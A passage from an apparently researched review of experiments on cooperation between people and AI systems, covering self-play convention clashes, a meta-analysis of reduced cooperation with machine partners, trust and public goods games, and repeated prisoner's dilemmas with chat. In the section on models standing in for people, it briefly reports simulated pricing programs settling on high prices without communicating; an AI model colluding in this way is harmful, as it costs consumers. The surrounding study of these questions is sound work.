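Training with one kind of partner, human or machine, may not prepare an AI for the other. The self-driving cars that Dafoe and colleagues described had trouble with human drivers. Tsvetkova and colleagues worry that driverless cars that learn from human driving could cause traffic jams when they meet each other. They recommend separate training for each kind of partner. They also recommend that experiments compare groups of people, groups of machines and mixed groups in the same study, and vary whether people know which players are machines.

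This is good evidence that mixed groups can surprise us, but it doesn't show how often they do. Tsvetkova and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate an idea and did not search the literature systematically. Most of the machines they discuss are simple programs. People might react differently to a language model that can explain its move or apologise for it, so we can't assume the older results apply to language models.

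The theoretical claim also has a stronger and a weaker version. In their summary, Tsvetkova and colleagues write that collective outcomes "cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone", but elsewhere they say only that such deduction is not necessarily possible. The weaker version is easier to defend, since some mixed groups may be quite predictable. It still justifies running the experiment, because nobody can tell in advance which groups are predictable.

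### Models can stand in for people

Researchers act on this view more often than they explicitly argue for it. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* relied on it by using computer agents in place of human bidders. In the most reasonable form of this view, researchers would explore a problem with models, through self-play or simulated participants, and then use people to confirm the most important results.

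Besides saving money, this approach avoids some ethical problems. A researcher can put models through a simulated military crisis, or let them manipulate each other, without harming anyone. Tsvetkova and colleagues advise researchers to intervene as little as possible when they release hidden programs into online communities, and Rahwan and colleagues warn that experiments on live systems may harm ordinary users. Some questions about people and machines may therefore be hard to study any other way.

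This approach has also worked at least once, in research on pricing, where simulations pointed to a real problem before anyone had confirmed it with people. In the simulations, simple learning programs could settle on high prices without communicating. In laboratory experiments, there was more collusion in markets that these programs shared with people than in markets with only people. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, studies of petrol stations and online shops support the same conclusion.

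There is even a mathematical argument for games of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Every two-player game of pure conflict has a strategy with this kind of guarantee. A program that finds the strategy by playing against copies of itself will do at least as well as the guarantee against any opponent, including a person who makes mistakes.

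The argument fails once the players can gain by cooperating. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work, but only if everyone does the same. A program that has learned one convention perfectly by practicing with copies of itself has no guarantee of doing well when it meets a driver who learned the other.

Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one copy to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following the American rule, and the other to move to the left, following an Indian convention. Another model described traffic scenes to both. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

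This test didn't include people either, and the researchers created the clash on purpose. But it shows that players with a shared goal and a common origin can still clash if they have learned different habits. People bring habits that no experimenter chose, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier partners.

The problem is more serious in mixed-motive games, where success also depends on what each side will accept as fair. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained with too narrow a range of partners may become badly overconfident. They favour simulations but also want studies of how well simulations match what happens after deployment.

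Simulated participants could solve this if they reproduced the variety of real people. Language models learn from human writing, and Hammond and colleagues think the models may pick up human tendencies from it, such as treating a negotiation as if one side can gain only at the other's expense. But a model can share some human biases and still differ from people in other ways. Rahwan and colleagues warned against assuming that machines resemble people, since machfine behaviour may be "qualitatively different, even alien".

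Simulated participants may not have to match people exactly, though. A company choosing among five negotiating models only needs the simulation to put them in the right order. If real people would accept 50% of the best model's offers and the simulation predicts 80%, no harm is done as long as the best model still comes first. If the simulation gets the order wrong, testing with people at the end may not help. The company will probably test only the one or two models that did best in simulation, so it won't find out that people would have preferred one it had dropped.

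### Other researchers already study people

Supporters of this view can point out that cooperative AI papers are not the natural place to look for experiments with people. Dafoe and colleagues found separate research communities in 2020, and there are good reasons for the separation. Rahwan and colleagues observed that the computer scientists and engineers who build AI systems rarely receive formal training in experimental methods, while behavioural scientists are less likely to have the expertise to judge AI techniques. An AI laboratory that recruits 30 students and writes its own questionnaire may therefore run a poor psychology experiment.

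There are also institutions for this kind of work. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development has a research centre, described in *Humans and Machines*, that studies machine behaviour and how people perceive and react to it, using methods from across the behavioural sciences. Rahwan worked there, as did one of Tsvetkova's co-authors. If the centre and others like it run good experiments, AI researchers can read the results and spend their own time on something else.

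To test this properly, someone would have to collect mixed studies and cooperative AI papers published since 2023, record where they appeared, and count how often each group cites the other. Nobody seems to have done this. The little evidence available does not suggest a sharp division between the two groups.

Some studies that mix people and models are mainly about people, such as those by Barak and Costa-Gomes and by Chen and Huang, which are about economic behaviour. *GLEE* and *RuleSmith* also had people play with models, but neither set out mainly to study people. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded Jaques and Levine to do such work rather than leaving it to psychologists.

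The citations are mixed as well. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues cited early experiments in which an artificial agent changed how a group of people behaved. The review of related work in Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report covers other accounts of multi-agent failure, the cooperative AI agendas and surveys of AI risk, but no experiments in which people played with machines. Other parts of the report draw on economics and political science.

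On the behavioural side, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) recommends the papers by Rahwan and colleagues and by Tsvetkova and colleagues, and a 1983 classic on the psychology of human-computer interaction. A reading list and one review section are weak evidence. They are consistent with two communities that know of each other but mostly build on their own work.

If so, the division of labour is a weak excuse for the imbalance. Dafoe and colleagues justified a separate field of Cooperative AI with a bet that it would start useful conversations between communities, including some outside AI, that weren't otherwise happening. By that reasoning, a good experiment in an economics journal fills the gap only once the people who build and test AI systems know about it.

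Some of the work is also hard to hand over. A psychologist can measure how people react to a finished model, but only those with access to the training process can train a model to work better with people. At some point they will probably need human partners too.

### Where the views part

**Do people treat a model as they treat a person?** Those who want to replace mixed play with experiments on people alone or models alone hope that the answer is yes, or at least that the difference is constant. If people always gave models 20% less, for example, researchers could measure the difference once and correct for it in later experiments. The case for mixed play depends on the difference varying with what the model says, what happened in earlier rounds or who gets the money. The case for prioritising AI-AI interaction doesn't depend on the answer. Those who would leave the matter to behavioural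 scientists can accept either answer, provided that it reaches the people who build the models.

Self-play can replace human partners only if a model's skill with copies of itself carries over to people in games where cooperation is possible. If it doesn't, mixed play becomes necessary for training as well as for measurement. That would also complicate the division of labour, because AI developers would have to bring people into their own work. Researchers who prioritise AI-AI interaction would have reason to worry too, because a model that plays well only with its copies may also fail with another company's model.

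**Can simulated people replace real ones?** Most of the studies on Teo's list compared models with existing human data. If the people in that data only ever played each other, a simulated participant could match it perfectly and still be wrong about how people treat a machine. The substitute view holds only if simulated participants can predict that reaction, or at least rank models as real people would. Supporters of mixed play expect them to fail when the presence of a machine changes what people do. If the simulations succeeded, AI researchers could study the human side without much help from psychologists, and there would be less reason to divide the work.

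**Will delegation make AI-AI interaction matter most?** The case for putting AI-AI interaction first depends on people soon handing important decisions to AI agents and then rarely intervening. If that happens, it would also suit researchers who now use models as substitutes for people, because games between models would be worth studying in their own right. Economists would still have plenty to study, but they could hardly do so without studying the agents too.

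The case for mixed play depends on people remaining involved, as partners or as owners who give instructions and step in. Evidence from older systems gives this some support. In Twitter data cited by Tsvetkova and colleagues, 22% of interactions were between people and automated accounts, and 2% were between two automated accounts. These data predate language-model agents, so they are weak evidence about the future share. On Wikipedia, where programs have long edited articles, two programs sometimes undo each other's changes for years. Much of this is routine maintenance, but some of it reflects disagreements between the people who run the programs.

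## Whether people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine

People often cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the game and on who else is playing. The gap is widest when a person can keep money from a partner at no risk. Researchers have looked for it in groups that mix people and supposed machines, but have not found it. Most of this evidence comes from experiments with scripted programs or partners falsely described as machines, so it is better evidence of the attitudes people bring to a first meeting with a language model than of how they treat one later.

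### Same moves, different label

People who contribute less to a shared pot when their partners are programs may be less willing to share with machines, or they may be reacting to behaviour that would have made them contribute less with any partner. Only the unwillingness to share with machines counts as a machine penalty. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, point out that this ambiguity is a particular problem in repeated games, where odd behaviour by a machine can disrupt cooperation.

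To isolate the effect of believing that a partner is a machine, researchers change only the partner's label. Makovi and colleagues kept the moves comparable by having people play both the partners labeled human and those labeled machine. Other researchers write a program that cooperates exactly as often as people do, or use the same program in every game and call it a person in some of them.

The partner's moves can be identical under both labels only if the partner doesn't react or the game lasts a single round. Over 20 rounds, someone who starts by giving a supposed machine slightly less may get less back and then cut their contribution again. The label still caused the whole difference, but the final gap can be larger than the initial difference in attitude.

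Most of these designs also involve deceiving participants, which economists generally avoid. Makovi and colleagues acknowledge that people who take part in many online studies may come to expect deception and disbelieve what they are told about their partner. If so, these experiments understate how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine.

### The average over earlier studies

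Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with a single partner they believed to be either a person or an artificial agent. They included only studies in which both kinds of partner performed equally well. The agents were robots, chatbots and virtual humans, and in some studies participants only imagined the encounter. They combined the results of 146 of these studies in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise results.

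They express each result as Hedges' *g*, which allows comparison between studies that measured different things:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂)/s

M₁ is the average for people with a machine partner, M₂ the average for people with a human partner, and *s* the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ within each group. *J* corrects for the slight exaggeration of effects in small samples. With 40 participants, it reduces the figure by about 2%. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means people showed less of the behaviour with machines.

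| Behaviour | Studies | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

Suppose people give a human partner 8 of 20 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. With an effect of −0.65, they would give a machine about 4.75 tokens. With an effect of −0.09, they would give it about 7.5, and since the interval for strategic behaviour includes zero, the data are also compatible with no difference. If gifts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a human partner gives more than a randomly chosen person with a machine partner about 68% of the time under the larger effect and 52% under the smaller one.

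The two results are compatible, even though both categories include economic games. Zhou and colleagues define prosocial behaviour as voluntary action meant to benefit somebody else, and one of their examples is the dictator game, where the other player can't respond. Anything people give in that game is a gift, so if they care less about a machine, they give it less. Strategic behaviour is defined as choices in games where each player has to anticipate what the other will do. Someone dividing £10 in an ultimatum game may offer a machine £4 without caring about it, because they expect it to turn down £1. As long as people expect machines and humans to respond similarly, self-interest leads to similar offers.

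This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it. Zhou and colleagues chose their categories after seeing what the studies had measured, and other researchers might have separated generosity from strategy differently. Studies with opposite results could also average out to near zero, but that is less of a concern here because results from the 13 studies of strategic behaviour varied little more than chance would produce. A small penalty remains possible, since the interval extends to −0.18.

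None of this evidence comes from studies of generative AI, which includes language models. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and none of the generative-AI studies they found met their criteria. They present their results as a baseline from before such systems, which later researchers can use to look for changes. Most of the studies also covered a single encounter, so they provide little evidence about how people treat a machine they have dealt with for weeks.

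### Trusting a machine and then taking advantage of it

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. It used a game that separates the two reasons to defect, fear and greed.

In the study's version of the Trust game, the first player can stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points each, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Handing over the decision is risky for the first player, but the second player faces no risk because they already know that the first player has cooperated. Other participants played a prisoner's dilemma. Each participant played only one of the two games, and played it once.

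Karpus and colleagues used a script as the AI partner. They first recorded how often people in each role cooperated with each other, then set the script to cooperate with the same probability. They told participants that it was an AI being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The table gives the percentage of participants who cooperated.

| Role | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
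|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Americans trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person. But when the AI had trusted them, only 34% chose the equal split, compared with 75% when the first player was human. Fear can't explain this, because the second player chose after the first had already trusted them and so faced no risk. Zhou and colleagues also found that, on average, people trusted machines as much as humans but were less generous to them.

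The American result in the prisoner's dilemma is similar but weaker. Americans cooperated 13 percentage points less with the AI than with a human. This gap was significant in a one-sided test, which tests only for lower cooperation with machines, but would narrowly have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Among Americans who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI, so expectations can't explain that gap either.

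The Japanese participants treated the two kinds of partner more alike. Japanese second players also cooperated less with the AI than with humans, by 10 points, but the study was too small to tell whether that gap was real. Karpus and colleagues estimate that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so their data don't quite establish their claim that the exploitation of cooperative machines is absent in Japan.

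There is better evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States. The difference between the countries was significant among second players in the Trust game (p < 0.01), but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The two groups also came from different recruitment platforms and took part at different times, so nationality may not be the only reason they behaved differently.

Guilt may be part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner reported average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited the AI reported an average of 2.5. Karpus and colleagues asked about feelings only after the game, so they can't tell whether expecting to feel guilty kept people from defecting.

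No person received the AI's points, so an American participant who took all 100 left nobody else worse off. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its payoff determined what another person earned. People may therefore cooperate less with machines partly because they correctly judge that no person will lose out. If so, the difference should shrink when a machine bargains on someone's behalf, although people may also distrust a partner who delegates the bargaining to a model.

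### Groups of supposed machines

Makovi and colleagues studied whether people cooperate less with partners they believe are machines, using a repeated public goods game with 1,988 Americans in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, worth 10 cents in total, and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens.

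All the players were human. Some groups knew this, while in others each player believed their three partners were machines, which the instructions described as "computer programs that make decisions". Each group played 20 rounds under one of five sets of rules. The gap in the table is how many more tokens people contributed per round when they believed their partners were human.

| What players could see and do | People | Gap in tokens (95% interval) |
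|---|---|---|
| See the group's total | 684 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 328 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and give rewards | 328 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 324 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do either | 324 | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Under the simplest rules, players contributed roughly 3 fewer of the 20 tokens when they believed their partner was a machine. Adding either rewards or punishments raised contributions whether players thought their partner was a human or a machine, so the gap remained. It disappeared only when players could use both rewards and punishments.

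A reward cost the giver 4 tokens and earned the recipient 12, while a punishment cost 4 and took 12 away. If all four players rewarded each other, each would spend 12 tokens and receive 36, for a profit of 24, twice what a player gains when everyone contributes fully. Even so, people were less willing to reward supposed machines, just as they were less willing to contribute to a shared pot with them. Where only rewards were available, people used 73% of their opportunities to reward supposed humans and 47% of those to reward supposed machines.

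Punishment was rare throughout, at 2% to 4% of opportunities, so frequent punishment can't explain why the gap closed. Makovi and colleagues suggest that the threat was enough. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three from supposed machines tended to lower their next contribution, as if to see whether they could earn the same rewards for less. They kept their contributions steady with supposed humans. When punishment was also possible, people no longer lowered their contributions in this way with supposed machines. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards and describe their explanation as exploratory.

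The gap disappeared among people with both tools, who gave supposed machines 1.8 tokens more and supposed humans 1 token less than groups with only one tool did. The drop in giving to supposed humans could easily be chance, but it accounts for about a third of the narrowing. Makovi and colleagues also recruited people for the different sets of rules on different days, so comparisons between the rows of the table are less reliable than they would be in a fully randomised design.

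Because the machines were a pretence, the study measures the effect of believing that a partner is a machine. Participants finished playing in November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few of them can have pictured a program that explains itself in fluent English. The study shows that the label "computer program" alone could lower contributions in 2022, but it gives no reason to assume that the label "language model" would have the same effect.

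### One machine among people

Makovi and colleagues also told some groups that only one or two of the other players were machines. These groups contributed no differently from groups whose members believed everyone was human. This was a side question in their study, but it is the main subject of *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026).

Each group in their experiment consisted of three people and one scripted bot, which the experimenters presented as either a human or an AI. The bot followed one of three rules: contribute everything, contribute nothing, or match the group's average from the previous round. The experiment tested all six combinations of label and rule. Players received 100 tokens in each of ten rounds, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5. The final sample was 236 people.

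Mutzner and colleagues expected people to contribute less when the bot was labelled as an AI. They estimate that people gave 0.5 tokens less, with a 90% interval from 3.9 less to 2.9 more. A penalty of more than about 4% of the endowment is therefore unlikely, whereas the penalty with the simplest rules in Makovi's study was between 12% and 20%. The label also made no clear difference to how participants played a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards with a supposed member of their group.

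The study's subtitle, "Behaviour, Not Identity, Drives Cooperation in Mixed-Agent Groups", is true of the group's behaviour, because people gave more after rounds in which others had given more. The bot's own behaviour had no clear effect. People responded in much the same way to a bot that contributed everything and one that contributed nothing, although the first earned each player 37.5 tokens more per round.

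This weakens the finding that the label had no effect. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had given. If they didn't react to a partner who gave nothing for ten rounds, they had little opportunity to treat that partner differently for being a machine. The analysis also allows for differences between individuals but not between groups, even though the three people in a group reacted to each other, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the reported one. Forty-four participants said they doubted the description of their group, although excluding them didn't change the main result.

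The two studies are still compatible. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that a human majority protects the group against the penalty. A simpler reason may be that a contribution to a mixed group still benefits the other people in it, whereas a player grouped with three supposed machines believes that no other person will get anything. This would fit the finding that Americans exploited an AI whose points went to nobody. If it is right, contributions should also fall gradually as machines replace people. To test that, researchers would have to vary the number of machines in larger groups and show participants what each player contributed.

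The bot followed a fixed script and couldn't adapt or communicate. The experiment shows that people can tolerate a silent group member labeled as an AI when they see only totals. A language model that argued for a larger contribution, or explained why it had contributed nothing, would be much harder to overlook.

### The same language model under three names

In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people in Guangzhou, aged 18 to 29, each played three repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 50 rounds. They believed they faced a human in one game, a rule-based AI in another and a language model in the third. In fact GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, chose the moves live in all three, with instructions to maximise its own score. One experimenter sat in for the model in a separate glass room, and another relayed the choices. The players weren't allowed to communicate.

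Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based AI and 47.7% with the declared language model. The gap of about six percentage points is equivalent to three rounds in 50. If labels had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence from these 30 participants is modest. If the result is real, familiarity with language models evidently isn't enough to make people cooperate with machines as much as with humans, since nearly all the participants used language models at least weekly.

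Using a live model made the experiment more realistic but the result harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo saw each participant's previous choices and could respond to them. Several participants said they had defected early against the supposed rule-based AI to see how it would react. The model may have retaliated, and participants may then have cooperated less because of the retaliation rather than the label. Jiang and colleagues describe the order of the games as random, but elsewhere they place the supposed human in the third game. If the human label always came last, practice could also explain part of the gap.

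Participants cooperated with the language model and the rule-based AI at almost exactly the same rate, but in questionnaires and interviews they distinguished sharply between the two. Of the 30 participants, 25 said they condemned a betrayal by the language model more strongly than one by the rule-based AI. One avoided defecting against the language model because it might mark them as a traitor. Others dismissed the rule-based AI's defections as fixed code. The questionnaire offered only the two machines as answers, so slight preferences may have appeared as large majorities.

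This is the only one of these label experiments in which a language model took part. It suggests that a small penalty can apply to language models too, at least when they play silently. It doesn't show whether the penalty persists when people can talk with the model.

### What people expect a model to choose

People may also treat a model differently because they expect it to think differently. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes tested this with a guessing game called the beauty contest. In groups of three, 72 students chose whole numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won £3, shared if players tied.

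If one player picks 23 and the other two pick 50, the average is 41 and the target, two thirds of the average, is 27.3. The player who picked 23 is closest and wins. To play well, a player has to guess how far the others will reason. Since no average can exceed 100, the target can't exceed about 67, so nobody should choose a higher number. If everyone realises this, the target can't exceed about 44, and so on down to zero. A low number therefore suggests that a player expects opponents to reason through many steps.

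The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Half of them chose lower numbers against the models, by an average of 18 points. Much of the change came from students who switched to zero, especially the 12 whom Barak and Costa-Gomes had classified as strong strategic reasoners. To qualify, a student had to choose zero in a two-player version of the game, where the lower number always wins, and pass two further checks.

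Some students who chose zero against the models cited the models' ability to reason. Others, to the researchers' surprise, expected the models to cooperate. Cooperation in this game can only mean picking the same number and sharing the prize, and it doesn't increase the players' total winnings because the prize is always £3. The answers show that some people expect goodwill from a language model, but not that they would return it in a game where doing so lowered their own payoff.

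The students' confidence in the models' reasoning was misplaced. Barak and Costa-Gomes had asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 for their choices beforehand, and both picked 50, which is what a player would choose without thinking about the others. The students learned this only at the end. Their mistake did them no harm, since any number below 50 beats two players who both choose 50. Recorded answers work as well as live ones in a game with a single simultaneous choice, so the students did play against real language models, though developers have long since replaced those models.

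One weakness of the comparison is that every student played against people first, then predicted other students' choices, and then played against the models. The students got no results in between, but they had more time to think about the game, and some might have chosen lower numbers the second time against any opponent. Reversing the order for half of them would have shown how much of the drop was due to the models.

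Even if students' beliefs about the models explain the whole drop, the effect of those beliefs on cooperation depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, someone who expects a perfectly rational and selfish partner has reason to defect. If the game is repeated with no known last round, the same person might cooperate more, because they can expect such a partner to account for what it would lose by cheating.

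## Repeated games in which people and models can talk

People cooperate much more with a machine when they can talk to it. In a 2026 experiment, one short chat before play raised cooperation with a language model from 49% to 84%, and people who could talk cooperated at least as much with the model as with each other. But in another large experiment where players could talk, people cooperated less with a model that always cooperated than with a person. They cooperated as much as they did with a person only when the model also looked after its own interests.

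### Nineteen messages

Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they are free to send and not binding. Before language models could hold a conversation, *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) tested whether cheap talk would help people cooperate with a program. Crandall and colleagues first compared 25 existing algorithms for repeated two-player games. One of them, S++, did well with other algorithms on every measure but did not reliably establish cooperation with people. They suspected that it needed a way to communicate, so they built S#, a version of S++ that can also send messages from a fixed list of 19.

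S# begins with a set of strategies and estimates the most each could earn. It drops those that can't reach its current target payoff, then favours those that fit the partner's latest proposal. It follows the chosen strategy for a few rounds, sends the matching messages, and adjusts its target based on what it earned. Because the messages come from the strategy it is about to follow, S# usually does what it has announced.

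In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games with each other and with S#. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken (in which each player wants the other to give way), and a game in which players do best by taking turns. The computer hid the partner's identity, and people could send only the 19 messages available to S#. The messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

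Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Many people abandoned cooperation that was working, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizeable share broke promises.

The study shows that a program can use very simple messages to help people cooperate. Many of the participants couldn't tell they were facing a program, so the study doesn't show whether people would respond the same way if they knew.

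### What a repeated game rewards

In the October 2026 version of *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, called matches here. Most played with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and were told that their partner was an AI chatbot. The rest played with other people. The model started each match with no memory of earlier ones. After each round, a match had an 80% chance of continuing, so its expected length was five rounds. The table shows a player's points in one round; each point was worth 8 pence.

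| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 37 | 17 |

Defecting earns more in any single round, but whether it earns more over a whole match depends on how the partner responds. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, note that people in laboratory experiments mostly use three strategies: always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. A grim-trigger player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the match.

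Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. Call the chance of another round δ, the payoff for mutual cooperation R, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator T, and the payoff for mutual defection P. Cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting from the start earns T once and P in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35

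The chance of another round is 0.8, well above the level at which cooperating starts to earn more than defecting. Cooperating earns an average of 150 points per match, compared with 105 for defecting, because a defector gains 7 points immediately but then loses 13 in each later round, of which there are four on average.

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, but defecting against it doesn't raise a player's total here either. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 37, then 0, then 30 in every later round, for an average total of 133.

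Even so, a player who expects the partner to defect whatever happens should defect too. Suppose some partners play grim trigger and the rest always defect. Against a grim-trigger partner, a player earns 150 by playing grim trigger and 105 by always defecting. Against a partner who always defects, the player earns 68 with grim trigger and 85 by always defecting. Grim trigger is the better choice as long as at least 27% of partners play it.

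Talking changes none of these payoffs, but it can convince a player that the partner is likely enough to cooperate.

### One chat before play

Anwar and Georgalos compared four treatments. In three of them, people played with GPT-5.2, with no chat, one chat of up to three minutes before each match, or a chat of up to two minutes before every round. In the fourth, people played with each other and chatted before every round. The table shows how often the human participants cooperated.

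| Partner and talk | All rounds | First round of a match | Last three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no talk | 48.9% | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the match | 84.1% | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 84.7% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76.3% | 82.8% | 80.0% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one point more. The treatment without chat gave nearly the same result as the games without chat that Jiang and colleagues ran with a language model identified as such, though the payoffs and the model were different.

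People who could talk before every round cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people who can talk cooperate less with a model than with a person, and only weak evidence that they cooperate more.

Anwar and Georgalos also suggest that people cooperated less with the model than with other people when they couldn't talk, and that talking removed this penalty. Their experiment can't show that, because they had no treatment in which people played with each other without talking. The closest comparison is a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same payoffs and the same chance of another round. When their participants couldn't talk, they cooperated with each other in 26% of rounds, which is less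 often than Anwar and Georgalos's participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 when they couldn't talk to it.

The two experiments can't be compared directly, because one choice in ten was reversed in Dvorak and Fehrler's game. But the relative effect of talk was similar. One chat raised cooperation between people from 26% to 79%, which closed 71% of the gap to full cooperation. With GPT-5.2, the figure is 69%.

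In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, by contrast, talking every round raised cooperation by another 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the difference to the model's consistency. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten matches and rarely defected first, so later conversation had little to repair. This is plausible, but people in the older experiment also had to explain choices that had gone wrong by chance, which they would have had to do with any partner. To separate the two explanations, Anwar and Georgalos would need to test pairs of people who talk only once per match in a game without these errors.

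### How a borrowed baseline changed the conclusion

In March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos published an earlier version of the study with 126 participants. It had only the two treatments in which people talked with GPT-5.2, so they used 108 of Dvorak and Fehrler's participants as the human comparison. In the last three matches, those participants cooperated with each other 94% of the time after one chat and 99% when they chatted every round. Cooperation with the model was about 82% in both treatments. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with AI but don't learn to trust it as they trust each other.

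The later version no longer supports this conclusion. When Anwar and Georgalos had people play with each other under the study's own rules, cooperation in the last three matches was only 80%, slightly below the 83% with GPT-5.2. The results with the model had hardly changed from the earlier version, but those for people were very different.

Dvorak and Fehrler's participants cooperated more even though their game included random errors and gave them less time to chat. The errors should have made cooperation harder, because they raise the share of grim-trigger partners needed to make it worthwhile from 27% to 40%. Something other than these two differences must have raised cooperation, perhaps the kind of people who took part. The gap reported in March therefore probably had little to do with the partner being an AI.

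The March version also reported fewer emotional and social messages in conversations with the AI. In the new data, 19% of people's contributions to the pre-round chats had social or emotional content when they were talking with GPT-5.2, compared with 9% when they were talking with another person. The new estimates don't clearly show a difference in either direction.

### Strategies, promises and threats

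People might cooperate equally often with a model and with a person but for different reasons. To test this, Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mixture of six known strategies would best reproduce people's choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. The table gives the estimated share of participants using each strategy.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no talk | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
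|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Cooperate only if both made the same choice last round | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish a defection for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

The strategy of always defecting almost disappeared once people could talk to the model. When they talked every round, their most common strategy was unconditional cooperation with GPT-5.2 and tit-for-tat with another person. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI.

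This second result is less certain. As long as nobody defects, someone who always cooperates makes the same choices as someone playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Only rounds after a defection help distinguish these strategies, and they made up 16% of rounds when people chatted with GPT-5.2 every round and 29% when they chatted with each other. The 25-point gap in unconditional cooperation has a 95% interval from −1 to 52.

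In the March version, the estimated share of unconditional cooperators fell as people gained experience, which is another reason to doubt that they had settled on trusting the model unconditionally. Anwar and Georgalos made a separate estimate for the last three matches of the treatment with GPT-5.2 and a chat every round. Only 12% were unconditional cooperators, while the share playing tit-for-tat had risen from zero to 21%.

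People and GPT-5.2 differed more clearly in what they wrote in the chats. Before a match, GPT-5.2 stated a recognisable rule for repeated play 98% of the time, most often tit-for-tat, while people did so 21% of the time. When two people chatted every round, the median contribution was two words long, and only 3% contained such a rule. People evidently don't need to spell out a strategy to cooperate.

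It also helped that the rule was familiar and that GPT-5.2 could say in one sentence that it would copy its partner's last move. When Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of simpler programs by trial and error, many learned strategies that people rarely use. One such strategy was to cooperate only after both players had defected, so pairs using it alternated between cooperation and defection. A human partner would probably find this strategy hard to work out, though the study only compared programs with people and did not have them play together.

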